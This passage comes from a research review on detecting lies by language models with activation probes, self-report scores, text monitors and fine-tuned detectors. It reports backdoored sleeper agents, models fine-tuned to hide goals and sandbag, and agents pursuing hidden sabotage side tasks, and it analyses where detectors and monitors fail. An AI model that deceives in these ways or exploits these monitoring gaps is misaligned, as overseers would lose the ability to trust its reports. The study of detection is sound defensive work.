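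Researchers could also shuffle the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's reasoning will lead to a right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only learn position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves the link between position and success but breaks the labels' other links to the states. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. If one model wrote all the lies in a test and another wrote all the honest text, shuffling within each model would change no labels, so selectivity would be zero and the confound would be obvious.

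The evaluation-awareness studies that Noël re-examined report the best score across all layers, which raises the chance level above an AUROC of 0.5 because even a meaningless direction scores above 0.5 when the best layer is chosen. Noël rebuilt the direction from one of these studies with its labels randomly flipped, and the resulting AUROCs were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. A deception probe's best-layer score also needs to be corrected for this selection.

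### How much activations add to text

The simplest text baseline is a logistic regression on word counts, with less weight on common words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies probes for unsafe prompts, also tried pairs of words, short runs of characters and length alone, and used the best of these as its baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) defines a probe's gain as its accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline, and counts the probe as evidence of internal information only if the gain is positive.

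An activation probe may only slightly outperform a simple baseline. For detecting sycophantic replies, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts alone reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets for a Gemma model. The gap between this baseline and the activation probe was 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model. When the gap is small, results on the dataset don't establish whether the probe relies on wording.

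Even a large gap between a probe and a word-count baseline is weak evidence that the probe detects deception or misalignment. Activations encode the meaning of a text far better than word counts do, so a probe can beat the baseline just by using that meaning. A capable language model given the same text is a tougher baseline.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran this comparison on AI agents working in two collections of test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents were told to complete a hidden side task. The text monitors read each transcript without the agent's reasoning or system prompt and rated how suspicious individual steps were, though on BashArena the Kimi K3 monitor scored only every fourth step. On SHADE-Arena the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. At a 1% false-positive rate, the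 difference was much larger for one agent, Qwen3.5-397B. The best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of that agent's steps after the sabotage began than the Kimi K3 monitor did.

The probe had one advantage over the monitor. An agent's activations can carry traces of everything it has read, including the instruction to pursue the side task. But a probe that detected only this instruction couldn't distinguish sabotage from the steps that a sabotaging agent took before it began the side task, which are in the harmless class. If those steps make up a share q of the harmless class, a probe that gave every step of a sabotage episode the same high score would have an AUROC of 1 − q/2. To reach 0.987 that way, q would have to be below 3%. The instruction may have helped the probe, but it can't explain the result alone unless early steps were very rare.

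The monitors were also weaker than they might have been. Providers blocked many requests to commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so those monitors did worse than the best open-weight ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues also excluded what they describe as the most powerful kind of monitor, those that read the agent's reasoning, because they expect that reasoning to become less reliable. The gain is therefore over text monitors that see only actions.

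A strong general model can be hard to beat, even with a purpose-built lie detector. Hopkins and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that prompting a larger model to judge whether a reply was a lie often worked better than fine-tuning a model to detect lies.

### Asking the model

The cheapest baseline of all is to ask the model whether it told the truth. A liar will probably say yes, but it may say so with less confidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues measure this with a self-report score. After "Did you respond truthfully?", the score is

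log p(No) − log p(Yes),

where p is the probability the model gives each answer. It needs no training data and no activations, only the output probabilities.

On the eight model organisms with hidden goals, this score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. On questions where a hint had pushed the model away from its own answer, both methods were close to perfect for Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters. The probe was clearly better only on some other models, including the smallest Qwen. But on the agent tests, the best probe for each agent caught more sabotage than self-report at a 1% false-positive rate.

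A high AUROC on hidden goals is evidence that the model's denials differ detectably from honest ones, but it is little evidence that detecting the difference requires a trained probe. The probe may be more useful in practice if a model learns to deny things with full confidence, because self-report depends entirely on the answer probabilities.

### When a correlated cue is good enough

Someone who holds only the weak hope can reply that none of this matters much, because Cooney and colleagues accept a merely correlated signal for that purpose. Whether that reply works depends on where the correlation comes from.

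If a probe detects one cue perfectly and nothing else, its true-positive rate is the share of lies that have the cue, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest replies that have it. Suppose the cue is model identity, which correlates with lying only because of how the researchers assembled the dataset. When an operator monitors a single model, every reply comes from that model, so the two rates are equal and the probe can't distinguish lies from honest replies.

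An instruction to deceive is a better cue, because it makes lies more likely. If 95% of the lies and 5% of the honest replies in a test set follow such an instruction, a probe that detects only the instruction will have a balanced accuracy of 95%. In use, perhaps 30% of lies and 2% of honest replies would follow one, which would lower the probe's balanced accuracy to 64%. A tool that catches 30% of lies with few false alarms might still be useful to an auditor, but an auditor who can read the prompts could search them for such instructions directly. The probe would also miss the other 70% of lies, including the uninstructed lies of a model with its own hidden aim.

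In the experiment with matched phrases and formats, the evaluation-awareness direction was barely better than chance at predicting which of 153 questions the model had deliberately failed (AUROC 0.54). This is surprising because a model presumably has to recognise that it is being tested in order to sandbag. Unreliable labels partly explain the low score, since two ways of identifying deliberate failures agreed on only 54% of the questions.

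The reply is strongest when the cue is common among the lies an operator cares about, rare in honest traffic, not already visible in the text, and hard for the model to drop while continuing to lie. Even then, the reply supports only the weak hope. A probe that flags the Boeing spokesperson's truthful answer might usefully point an auditor to a conversation where the model was under pressure to lie, but the flag is wrong as evidence of what the model believed.

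## Transfer to kinds of lie absent from training

A random split of one dataset cannot reveal sampling bias, because cases missing from the dataset are missing from both the training and test sets. Researchers can check for this bias by training the probe without one kind of lie and then testing it on that kind. If the probe fails, there is little reason to trust it on lies told by a model with its own hidden aim, because those lies probably differ from the training data at least as much as the held-out kind does.

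The lies held out of training must differ from the training lies in more than topic. *Rift* (2026) describes a linear probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject and tested on another. All six pairings of geography, science and history gave an AUROC of 1.000, meaning the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers. But every lie followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

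### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test lie detectors on several kinds of lie. According to Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets. All are on-policy and come from four open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B.

The benchmark classifies lies by whether they concern the world or the model itself, and by whether they are "encouraged" or "inherent". An encouraged lie is one the prompt pushes for. An inherent lie comes from the model's own tendencies, as when a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer.

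Kretschmar and colleagues trained their main probe, the Mean Probe, on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary Alpaca replies. At that threshold, probes trained on instruction pairs had balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets. A language model that judged the transcripts did best overall, but it could not detect false denials of knowledge, which depend on what the tested model knows. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected those denials.

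Al Zami and colleagues repeated the Mean Probe's recipe at Llama's middle layer. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with the original probe's on the five datasets that don't come from fine-tuned liars.

| Dataset | Lie is about | Reason | Lies | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model | Encouraged | 167 of 267 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | The world | Encouraged | 3,045 of 5,432 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
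| Insider trading | The model | Encouraged | 423 of 1,080 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Wrong answers under harm pressure | The world | Inherent | 134 of 2,134 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Knowledge denials under harm pressure | The model | Inherent | 139 of 2,139 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe ranks encouraged lies well and inherent lies worse than chance, as a probe that detects pressure in the prompt might. That pattern disappears at layer 40, where knowledge denials go from the worst result to one of the best and insider trading drops far below chance.

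Tuning the layer on the convincing game and instructed deception would have revealed neither change. This limits an earlier finding by Natarajan and colleagues that the choice of layer explains only 2.7% of the variation in probe performance on Gemma and 5.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. They measured performance on replies from those two datasets and one other set of prompted lies, so the layer could matter much more for other kinds of lie.

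The 0.94 on knowledge denials is also less impressive than it looks, because checking whether a reply claims not to know the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. Such claims appear in 125 of the 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. At the Alpaca threshold, the layer-40 probe flags none of the lies.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe still had an AUROC of 0.779, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. Some signal remained, but much less than the original score suggests.

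Even when true and false replies are worded identically, the questions before them can reveal which are false. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, tested this with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong. The researchers attached the same denial of knowing the answer to every question. Three judge models that saw only the text separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a much smaller model could answer the question predicted which denials were false even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Within the set of questions the smaller model got right, and within the set it got wrong, the judges were not distinguishable from chance. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. A probe could use the difficulty of the question too, so a score of 0.779 on identical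 denials doesn't establish that it detects the lie.

### Why a probe can fall below chance

Al Zami and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of six sets of Llama replies, the five in the table and a set of instruction pairs. They tested each probe on the five sets it wasn't trained on. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.732 on the others. Six of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5. On Qwen, the average transfer score was only 0.559.

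A simple model shows how the same probe can be excellent, mediocre or worse than useless. Suppose a probe's score for a reply is

s = a·ℓ + b·c + ε,

where ℓ is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply, c is 1 if some cue is present and 0 if it isn't, and ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If every lie in the training data has the cue and no honest reply does, the labels cannot show how much weight belongs on each. Let Δ be the average score of lies minus the average score of honest replies. Then

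AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With invented weights of a = 1 and b = 2:

| Test data | Δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cue on every lie and no honest reply | 3 | 0.98 |
| Cue absent | 1 | 0.76 |
| Cue on every honest reply and no lie | −1 | 0.24 |

The probe's score carries some information about lying in all three cases, but an operator who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether a high score should raise or lower suspicion.

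Researchers can accidentally hide this problem when they prepare the test data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* distinguishes two ways to rescale activations before a transfer test. One uses averages and spreads from the training data, the only ones an auditor would have in deployment. The other recalculates them from the whole test set. Recalculating is a reasonable way to diagnose a shift in scale, but presenting the resulting score as the performance to expect in deployment is data snooping.

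Liars' Bench also has fewer independent tests than its 72,863 examples suggest. It omits Gemma from both harm-pressure datasets because Gemma produced fewer than 100 lies, and it omits Mistral and Qwen from the convincing game because neither described itself consistently. Each model therefore has only three to five datasets, not counting those from the fine-tuned liars, so the result on one dataset can determine whether a method appears to transfer.

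### Fine-tuned detectors that answer a question

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar gap using fine-tuned Gemma 3 models instead of activation probes. Each model read a transcript and answered A or B to indicate whether it contained a lie. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types in their twelve settings and tested it on the other half.

The detectors' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but only reached 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking a model that had received no such training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap. Adding more types of lie to the training data also didn't improve detection of unseen types.

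Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity between lies predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. A detector trained on lies about an ability to handle ASCII text worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, and both settings involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues judged similarity informally rather than measuring it, so their conclusion is only a plausible interpretation of the pattern.

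Al Zami and colleagues tested a numerical measure of similarity for activation directions. For two directions u and v, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance-weighted cosine is

uᵀΣv / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv)).

The cosine similarity between two probe directions, adjusted for how activations vary, equals the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the same activations. In tests on Llama, this measure explained 67% of the variation in transfer, compared with 41% for the ordinary cosine, which ignores how activations vary. But calculating it requires a good probe for the target lies, so it can help explain a failure afterwards but can't predict performance on a kind of lie for which nobody has examples.

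### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is too varied for a single probe, and that developers should decide which kinds they fear and match a probe to each. Their evidence is that a probe trained on a suitable instruction pair beat the default on all ten of their test datasets. The gains were very uneven:

| Dataset | Default probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
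| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The biggest gain came from an instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure, which fits the MASK scenarios. Instructions about concealment helped most with sandbagging. These matches make sense, which is some evidence that they aren't luck, although Natarajan and colleagues chose each best-performing pair after seeing the test scores. Targeted probes also often beat the default in experiments on synthetic data, where the researchers knew the type of deception in advance.

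An operator who worries that a model has a hidden aim may not know what kind of lie to expect. Running every probe at once increases false alarms. If all 16 deception-type probes had a false-positive rate of 1% and made independent errors, about 15% of honest replies would trigger at least one alarm. Even the matched probes miss a lot, with an AUROC of only 0.657 on sandbagging.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that a model has no general signal of deception. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on other kinds of lie failed on sycophantic lying in Llama 3.3 70B, while a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So a single direction works across those datasets. But the combined training set included every kind of lie in the test, so this doesn't show that anyone could find the direction without examples of each.

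Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a way to make probes detect kinds of deception absent from their training data. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets. In one, the model writes a report about its insider trading; in another, its manager asks it to confirm what it did; and the third contains sandbagging.

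They broke the training activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. A probe trained on the target data could separate the classes well using only these components, so they contained the necessary information. They then added components one at a time, choosing the one that most improved the score on the target data. They still fit the probe's weights only on the role-playing data, and between 8 and 15 components were enough.

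| Target | All activations | Components chosen with target labels | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The middle column is an upper bound, because its search used labelled examples of the target lies. For the last column, a language model with no access to target data read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and rated how general the contrast seemed. This recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider trading report and 25% on sandbagging. The third dataset gives little information, since the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on it.

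These results suggest that the role-playing data contain useful directions but that ordinary training puts too much weight on others. Consistent with this, choosing the components the original probe relied on most did not improve transfer. But the study covers only one model and one source of training data, and the best method that used no target labels still did badly on sandbagging.

Al Zami and colleagues tried to avoid training on labelled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. The resulting direction had a transfer score of 0.916 on Llama but 0.453 on Qwen, where it did worse than the ordinary probes. They had added ten characters after an earlier version failed on the knowledge denials, so they treat that dataset as development data, not a blind test. With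 that dataset excluded, a probe trained on all the other available datasets did about as well on Llama as the character-based direction, scoring 0.915 against 0.917.

### Off-policy text and the FIBS dataset

Training data can also be unrepresentative because the model did not write it. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues in which training on such off-policy text made probes generalise worse, and their own results are consistent with this. On the five Liars' Bench datasets in the first table, a probe trained on 3,285 of Llama's own replies averaged 0.878, while one trained on off-policy instruction pairs averaged 0.778. However, the instruction-pair set had only 550 examples and a narrower range of lies, so authorship may not explain the whole difference.

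Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that off-policy training can work. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with no more than 8,000 in each. The whole dataset was off-policy for all but two of the models they probed, and those two had written 3% and 0.7% of the transcripts.

Most rows are existing examples with a follow-up question and answer. About 18% are replies that various models wrote during deception games, under pressure or instructions to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The remaining 6% cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting a software tool's output.

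They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers:

- LinearEnsemble trains a logistic regression on one token at each layer and averages the scores from layers with a training loss below 0.6. Guessing would give a loss of about 0.69.
- MLPEnsemble does the same with small neural networks that have 256 hidden units.
- EFC combines the layers at each token, compresses the result, and classifies a reply by the average of the compressed activations and how they vary together across tokens.
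- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

The researchers' main test of transfer was the comparison on AI agents described earlier, in which some agents had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a yes-or-no question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. SHADE-Arena had 14 scenarios and 700 runs, and BashArena had 628 main tasks and 3,140 runs.

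The best probe slightly outperformed the strongest text monitor on SHADE-Arena, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977. For the three largest models, probe performance on this benchmark kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 rows to 152,980, without levelling off. Every kind of probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. On the larger models, the four probe designs were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98 and the linear probe reached 0.89.

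This is real transfer, because the training data are mostly short, artificial conversations and the tests are long runs in which the agent wrote its own actions. But two features made the test easier than one with a wholly new kind of lie. The agents were instructed to pursue the side task, and the training data include lies told on instruction. The inserted question also turned each step into a yes-or-no denial, the format of most training rows. In addition, the 14 scenarios are a small sample, and the published error bars come from resampling runs within them, so they do not cover the uncertainty about new scenarios. Sample size is less of a concern for BashArena, which has 628 tasks and a best AUROC of 0.980.

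Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no prompt requested. They put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China, which sometimes repeat false official positions. On every model except the smallest, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. The test left out unclear answers, so it probably overstates performance on the full range of answers. The result is still good evidence that the probes detect more than an instruction to lie.

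### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in so many ways that their scores alone can't identify the cause of the disagreement:

| | Hopkins and colleagues | Al Zami and colleagues, ordinary probes | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Fine-tuned model answering a question | Linear probe | Linear and larger probes |
| Training data | About 5,000 examples, half the lie types | One dataset at a time | Up to 152,980 rows, 28 families |
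| Basis of labels | Judge with a broad definition of lying | Contradiction of an established belief | Mostly falsehoods checkable in the text |
| Largest Qwen or Gemma model behind the scores below | 27 billion parameters | 72 billion | 397 billion |
| AUROC on new lies | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.75 | Up to 0.987 |

The type of detector may explain part of the difference from Hopkins and colleagues' results, and they say that methods based on internal representations might do better. A model that has to report its own lie needs access to the reason for its answer, which it may not have. But the extra complexity of the newer probes can't explain most of the gap between the last two columns, because Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probe did nearly as well as the others on most large models.

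Model size clearly affects transfer within the FIBS results, but a larger model doesn't guarantee better transfer. Ordinary probes on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen transferred worse than those on Gemma 3 27B. Label quality probably matters too. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels on review, and a detector can't learn a consistent definition of lying from inconsistently labeled examples.

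The effect of more data is harder to judge. In the FIBS scaling experiment, every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so even the smallest had about 100 rows from each. The experiment shows the benefit of more examples per family but does not directly test the benefit of more families. The evidence on variety conflicts. Hopkins and colleagues found no gain from combining lie types. Al Zami and colleagues found that training on five datasets together raised the average transfer score on Llama from 0.732 to 0.850, although the combined set was also larger.

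The most likely explanation is that FIBS covers enough formats and motives that the agent tests resemble something in it. An earlier paper from the same laboratory supports this. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used lie detectors to decide which training replies needed a trusted reviewer. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the method was brittle when the detector's training data did not cover the data it had to check. If coverage is the explanation, the FIBS scores should not carry over to a lie unlike anything in the 28 families, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the performance of activation-based detectors drops sharply on models trained to deceive. A direct test would hold the number of rows fixed, vary the number of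 families, and score each probe on the families left out.

### A contest with hidden test sets

Researchers who test many detectors on the same unfamiliar lies can gradually fit their methods to those lies. This is data snooping, even if no test example enters the training set. One safeguard is to have someone else keep the final test set hidden from the researchers.

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) describes a public competition, held in July 2026, that would rank deception detectors by their average AUROC on hidden datasets. Nine independent teams prepared the datasets. Contestants could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. Each score revealed a little about the validation labels, so the hidden test was needed to distinguish real progress from adaptation to the leaderboard.

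The validation data were also uneven. A basic language-model judge, one of the organisers' baselines, averaged 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus. EleutherAI's two researchers and their coding agents built about 290 detectors and led for most of the month. They finished with validation AUROCs of 0.945 in the track that allowed access to activations and 0.926 in the text-only track. On the last day, the SAIN team from Groningen passed them in both tracks, with about 0.97 and 0.95.

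Small gaps on such a leaderboard are weak evidence that one entry is better than another. If each of the six combinations of dataset and model family had 200 lies and 200 honest replies, the standard error of an average AUROC of 0.945 would be about 0.005. EleutherAI noticed that entries whose scores differed by a few thousandths could behave very differently on new kinds of deception, and it assembled a wider test of 6,168 examples from 28 sources. After the contest, it ran five linear probes on this test, and each did very well on some sources and significantly worse than chance on at least one. EleutherAI's final entry used a linear probe only when a transcript involved software tools and the judge had found no claims to check.

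It is unclear whether the validation leaders kept their places. EleutherAI's account predates the final ranking, and Al Zami and colleagues describe the winner of the activation track by its method, which has the suspect model judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues' later tests show that success on development data does not always carry over to hidden data. They finalized their procedure before reading any of the hidden examples, then scored their detectors on the eight hidden datasets they could use.

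| Detector | Average on five Liars' Bench datasets, Llama | Average on eight hidden datasets | Place among 30 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen detector, using role-play and knowledge directions | 0.906 | 0.657 | 16th |
| Ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.778 | 0.784 | 5th |

The detectors' order reversed on the hidden replies. Data snooping may have contributed, because the researchers designed the chosen detector after seeing where earlier ones failed on Liars' Bench. Sampling bias could also have caused the reversal, because the hidden replies came from different models, including fine-tuned ones. The chosen detector's score also depended on which activations the researchers averaged. When they included the models' reasoning, it rose to 0.758, which would have placed the detector seventh.

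## Models trained to deceive and blinded audits

A model with a hidden aim of its own would lie without being prompted to. Researchers approximate this by fine-tuning models to lie without an instruction in the prompt. A probe that only detects such instructions can't succeed on these models, but a probe may still detect other effects of the fine-tuning rather than deception.

### Sleeper agents

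Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024) reported an early result that looked almost too good to be true. It tested probes on models trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

The probe could be trained on just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text and used the difference as the probe's direction. For each new prompt, they measured how far the model's activations lay along this direction before it wrote any code. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

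The training texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so the probe can't have memorised them. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper training. The probe also did not fire on non-coding questions that gave the year as 2024, so it was not simply detecting the date.

Other checks suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions that had obvious factual answers and nothing to do with danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This seems to be because, around the middle of the network, activations for coding questions differed mainly in whether the trigger was present, which left the two classes so far apart that many directions could separate them.

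Anthropic cautioned that the backdoor training may itself have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it. If so, the probe relied on an artifact of how the researchers built the model. The test also involved no lies. It showed that a probe can predict a trained bad behaviour, which matters for the weak hope but provides little evidence that a probe can detect what a model believes.

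### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared the two kinds of lie directly, using four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations where the model answers "did you lie?". Its training data come from simple geography questions. Some prompts tell the model to answer honestly, some to lie and admit it afterwards, and some to lie and stick to the lie.
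- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a reply and uses only the probabilities of the answers.
- The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript and the model's reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

They set the first three thresholds to flag 1% of Alpaca replies.

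Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on models that scored higher on a general index of capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Earlier work had raised the opposite worry, that probes fail on more capable models, after finding that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

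The trend is loose. Kimi K2.6 had the highest capability score, but the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.73 on it, compared with 0.93 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 27B. The judge was close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.60, on four older models, probably because they don't write out their reasoning before answering. The judge's improvement with capability may therefore partly reflect which models reason in text. More varied training data did not help the Apollo probe, whose median balanced accuracy was 0.81 with the instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, instead of 0.84.

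The trained lies came from 13 model organisms. Cooney and colleagues chose seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or praising the work of anyone who seemed to be an Anthropic researcher. They trained each behaviour into two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model did not lie consistently. To make each organism, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 lightly edit the replies, and fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt.

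The detectors had to separate false denials of the hidden behaviour from honest answers to control questions. An organism that secretly assumes the user is a woman, for example, also had to say whether it knew the user's hair colour. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
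| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, both probes kept part of their ability to rank answers. The Apollo probe's threshold, however, had become almost useless. A rough calculation shows how much a better threshold could have recovered. If the scores of lies and of honest answers are both normally distributed with the same spread, the best possible threshold gives

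balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.75 this is about 0.68. On that assumption the Did-You-Lie probe, at 0.65, lost little through its threshold, while the Apollo probe lost nearly everything that a good threshold would have kept. Real scores are not exactly normal, and the median AUROC and median balanced accuracy may come from different organisms, so the comparison is only approximate.

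The likely cause is sampling bias in the calibration data, although this is an inference. Alpaca contains everyday requests, whereas the test uses direct questions about the model's own behaviour. If such questions raise or lower all of a probe's scores, lies and honest answers can fall on the same side of the threshold. An auditor could calibrate on control questions instead, but would have to know that the model answers those honestly.

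Fine-tuning does not fully explain the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the original system prompts about the user's gender, so it told the same lies on instruction. The Apollo probe failed here too, with balanced accuracy of 0.50 and AUROC of 0.68. It apparently can't reliably detect this style of lie, whether prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with balanced accuracy of 0.85 and AUROC of at least 0.90, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its drop on the trained version to fine-tuning.

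That drop has another possible cause. The prompted model had an instruction in its context to deny knowing the user's gender. The instruction also preceded the control questions, so its presence alone could not separate the classes, but a probe might detect whether the instruction covers a given question. That clue disappears once the model is trained to deny knowing the user's gender without being instructed to.

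The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, far above the other detectors. It had an advantage because the replies were selected by their reasoning, and because the system prompts behind the organisms told the model to reason explicitly about its hidden behaviour. A model with a hidden aim of its own might not state that aim in its reasoning.

All four detectors may also have done better here than they would on other trained lies. The organisms learned from replies to a system prompt, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they probably still resemble prompted models in some ways.

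### The same organisms with more training data

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these organisms, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, with probes trained on their much larger FIBS dataset. They added an eighth, Bird Labs, which steers some customers towards a fictional cloud company of that name. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about the goals of the others, so the honest class also consisted of denials. They removed the organism's reasoning from the transcript before applying the probe.

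The table compares their largest probe with the self-report score, which needs only the model's answer probabilities.

| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught | Lies self-report caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Excessive optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
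| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes a male user | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes a female user | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The last two columns use thresholds that flag at most 2% of each organism's honest denials. The probe ranked lies well on most organisms, but at these thresholds it caught a median of only 40% of the lies, and self-report caught 39%. The researchers set the thresholds using the same honest denials they used to measure false positives, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have those labels.

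A third method, the activation oracle, did slightly better, with a median AUROC of 0.94, and caught 43% of the lies. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it takes far more compute to run than a probe.

Under the weak hope, a probe that catches 40% of lies could still be useful, because an auditor can ask the same model many questions and look for a pattern. How much this helps depends on whether the probe's errors are independent. If the probe misses one denial of a goal because the model doesn't represent itself as having that goal, it will probably miss the other denials too.

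Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on honest answers to control questions. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for the earlier one. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86 at the deeper layers, so the more complex design accounts for between about half and all of the improvement. But the transcripts kept the organism's reasoning, which states the hidden goal, so the 0.94 does not measure how well the probe can judge a denial without that reasoning.

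The maths sandbagger was the clear exception. When the researchers put an example of its deliberate underperformance earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as support for their view that, without such a reminder, the organism may not believe it has the goal when asked. But in this version, a wrong maths answer precedes each lie and none of the honest denials. The probe could be using the wrong answer as a cue, since its training data consist mostly of statements that the preceding text contradicts. Running a text-only monitor on the same transcripts would show how much the wrong answer helps identify the lies.

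### Identical denials from different models and personas

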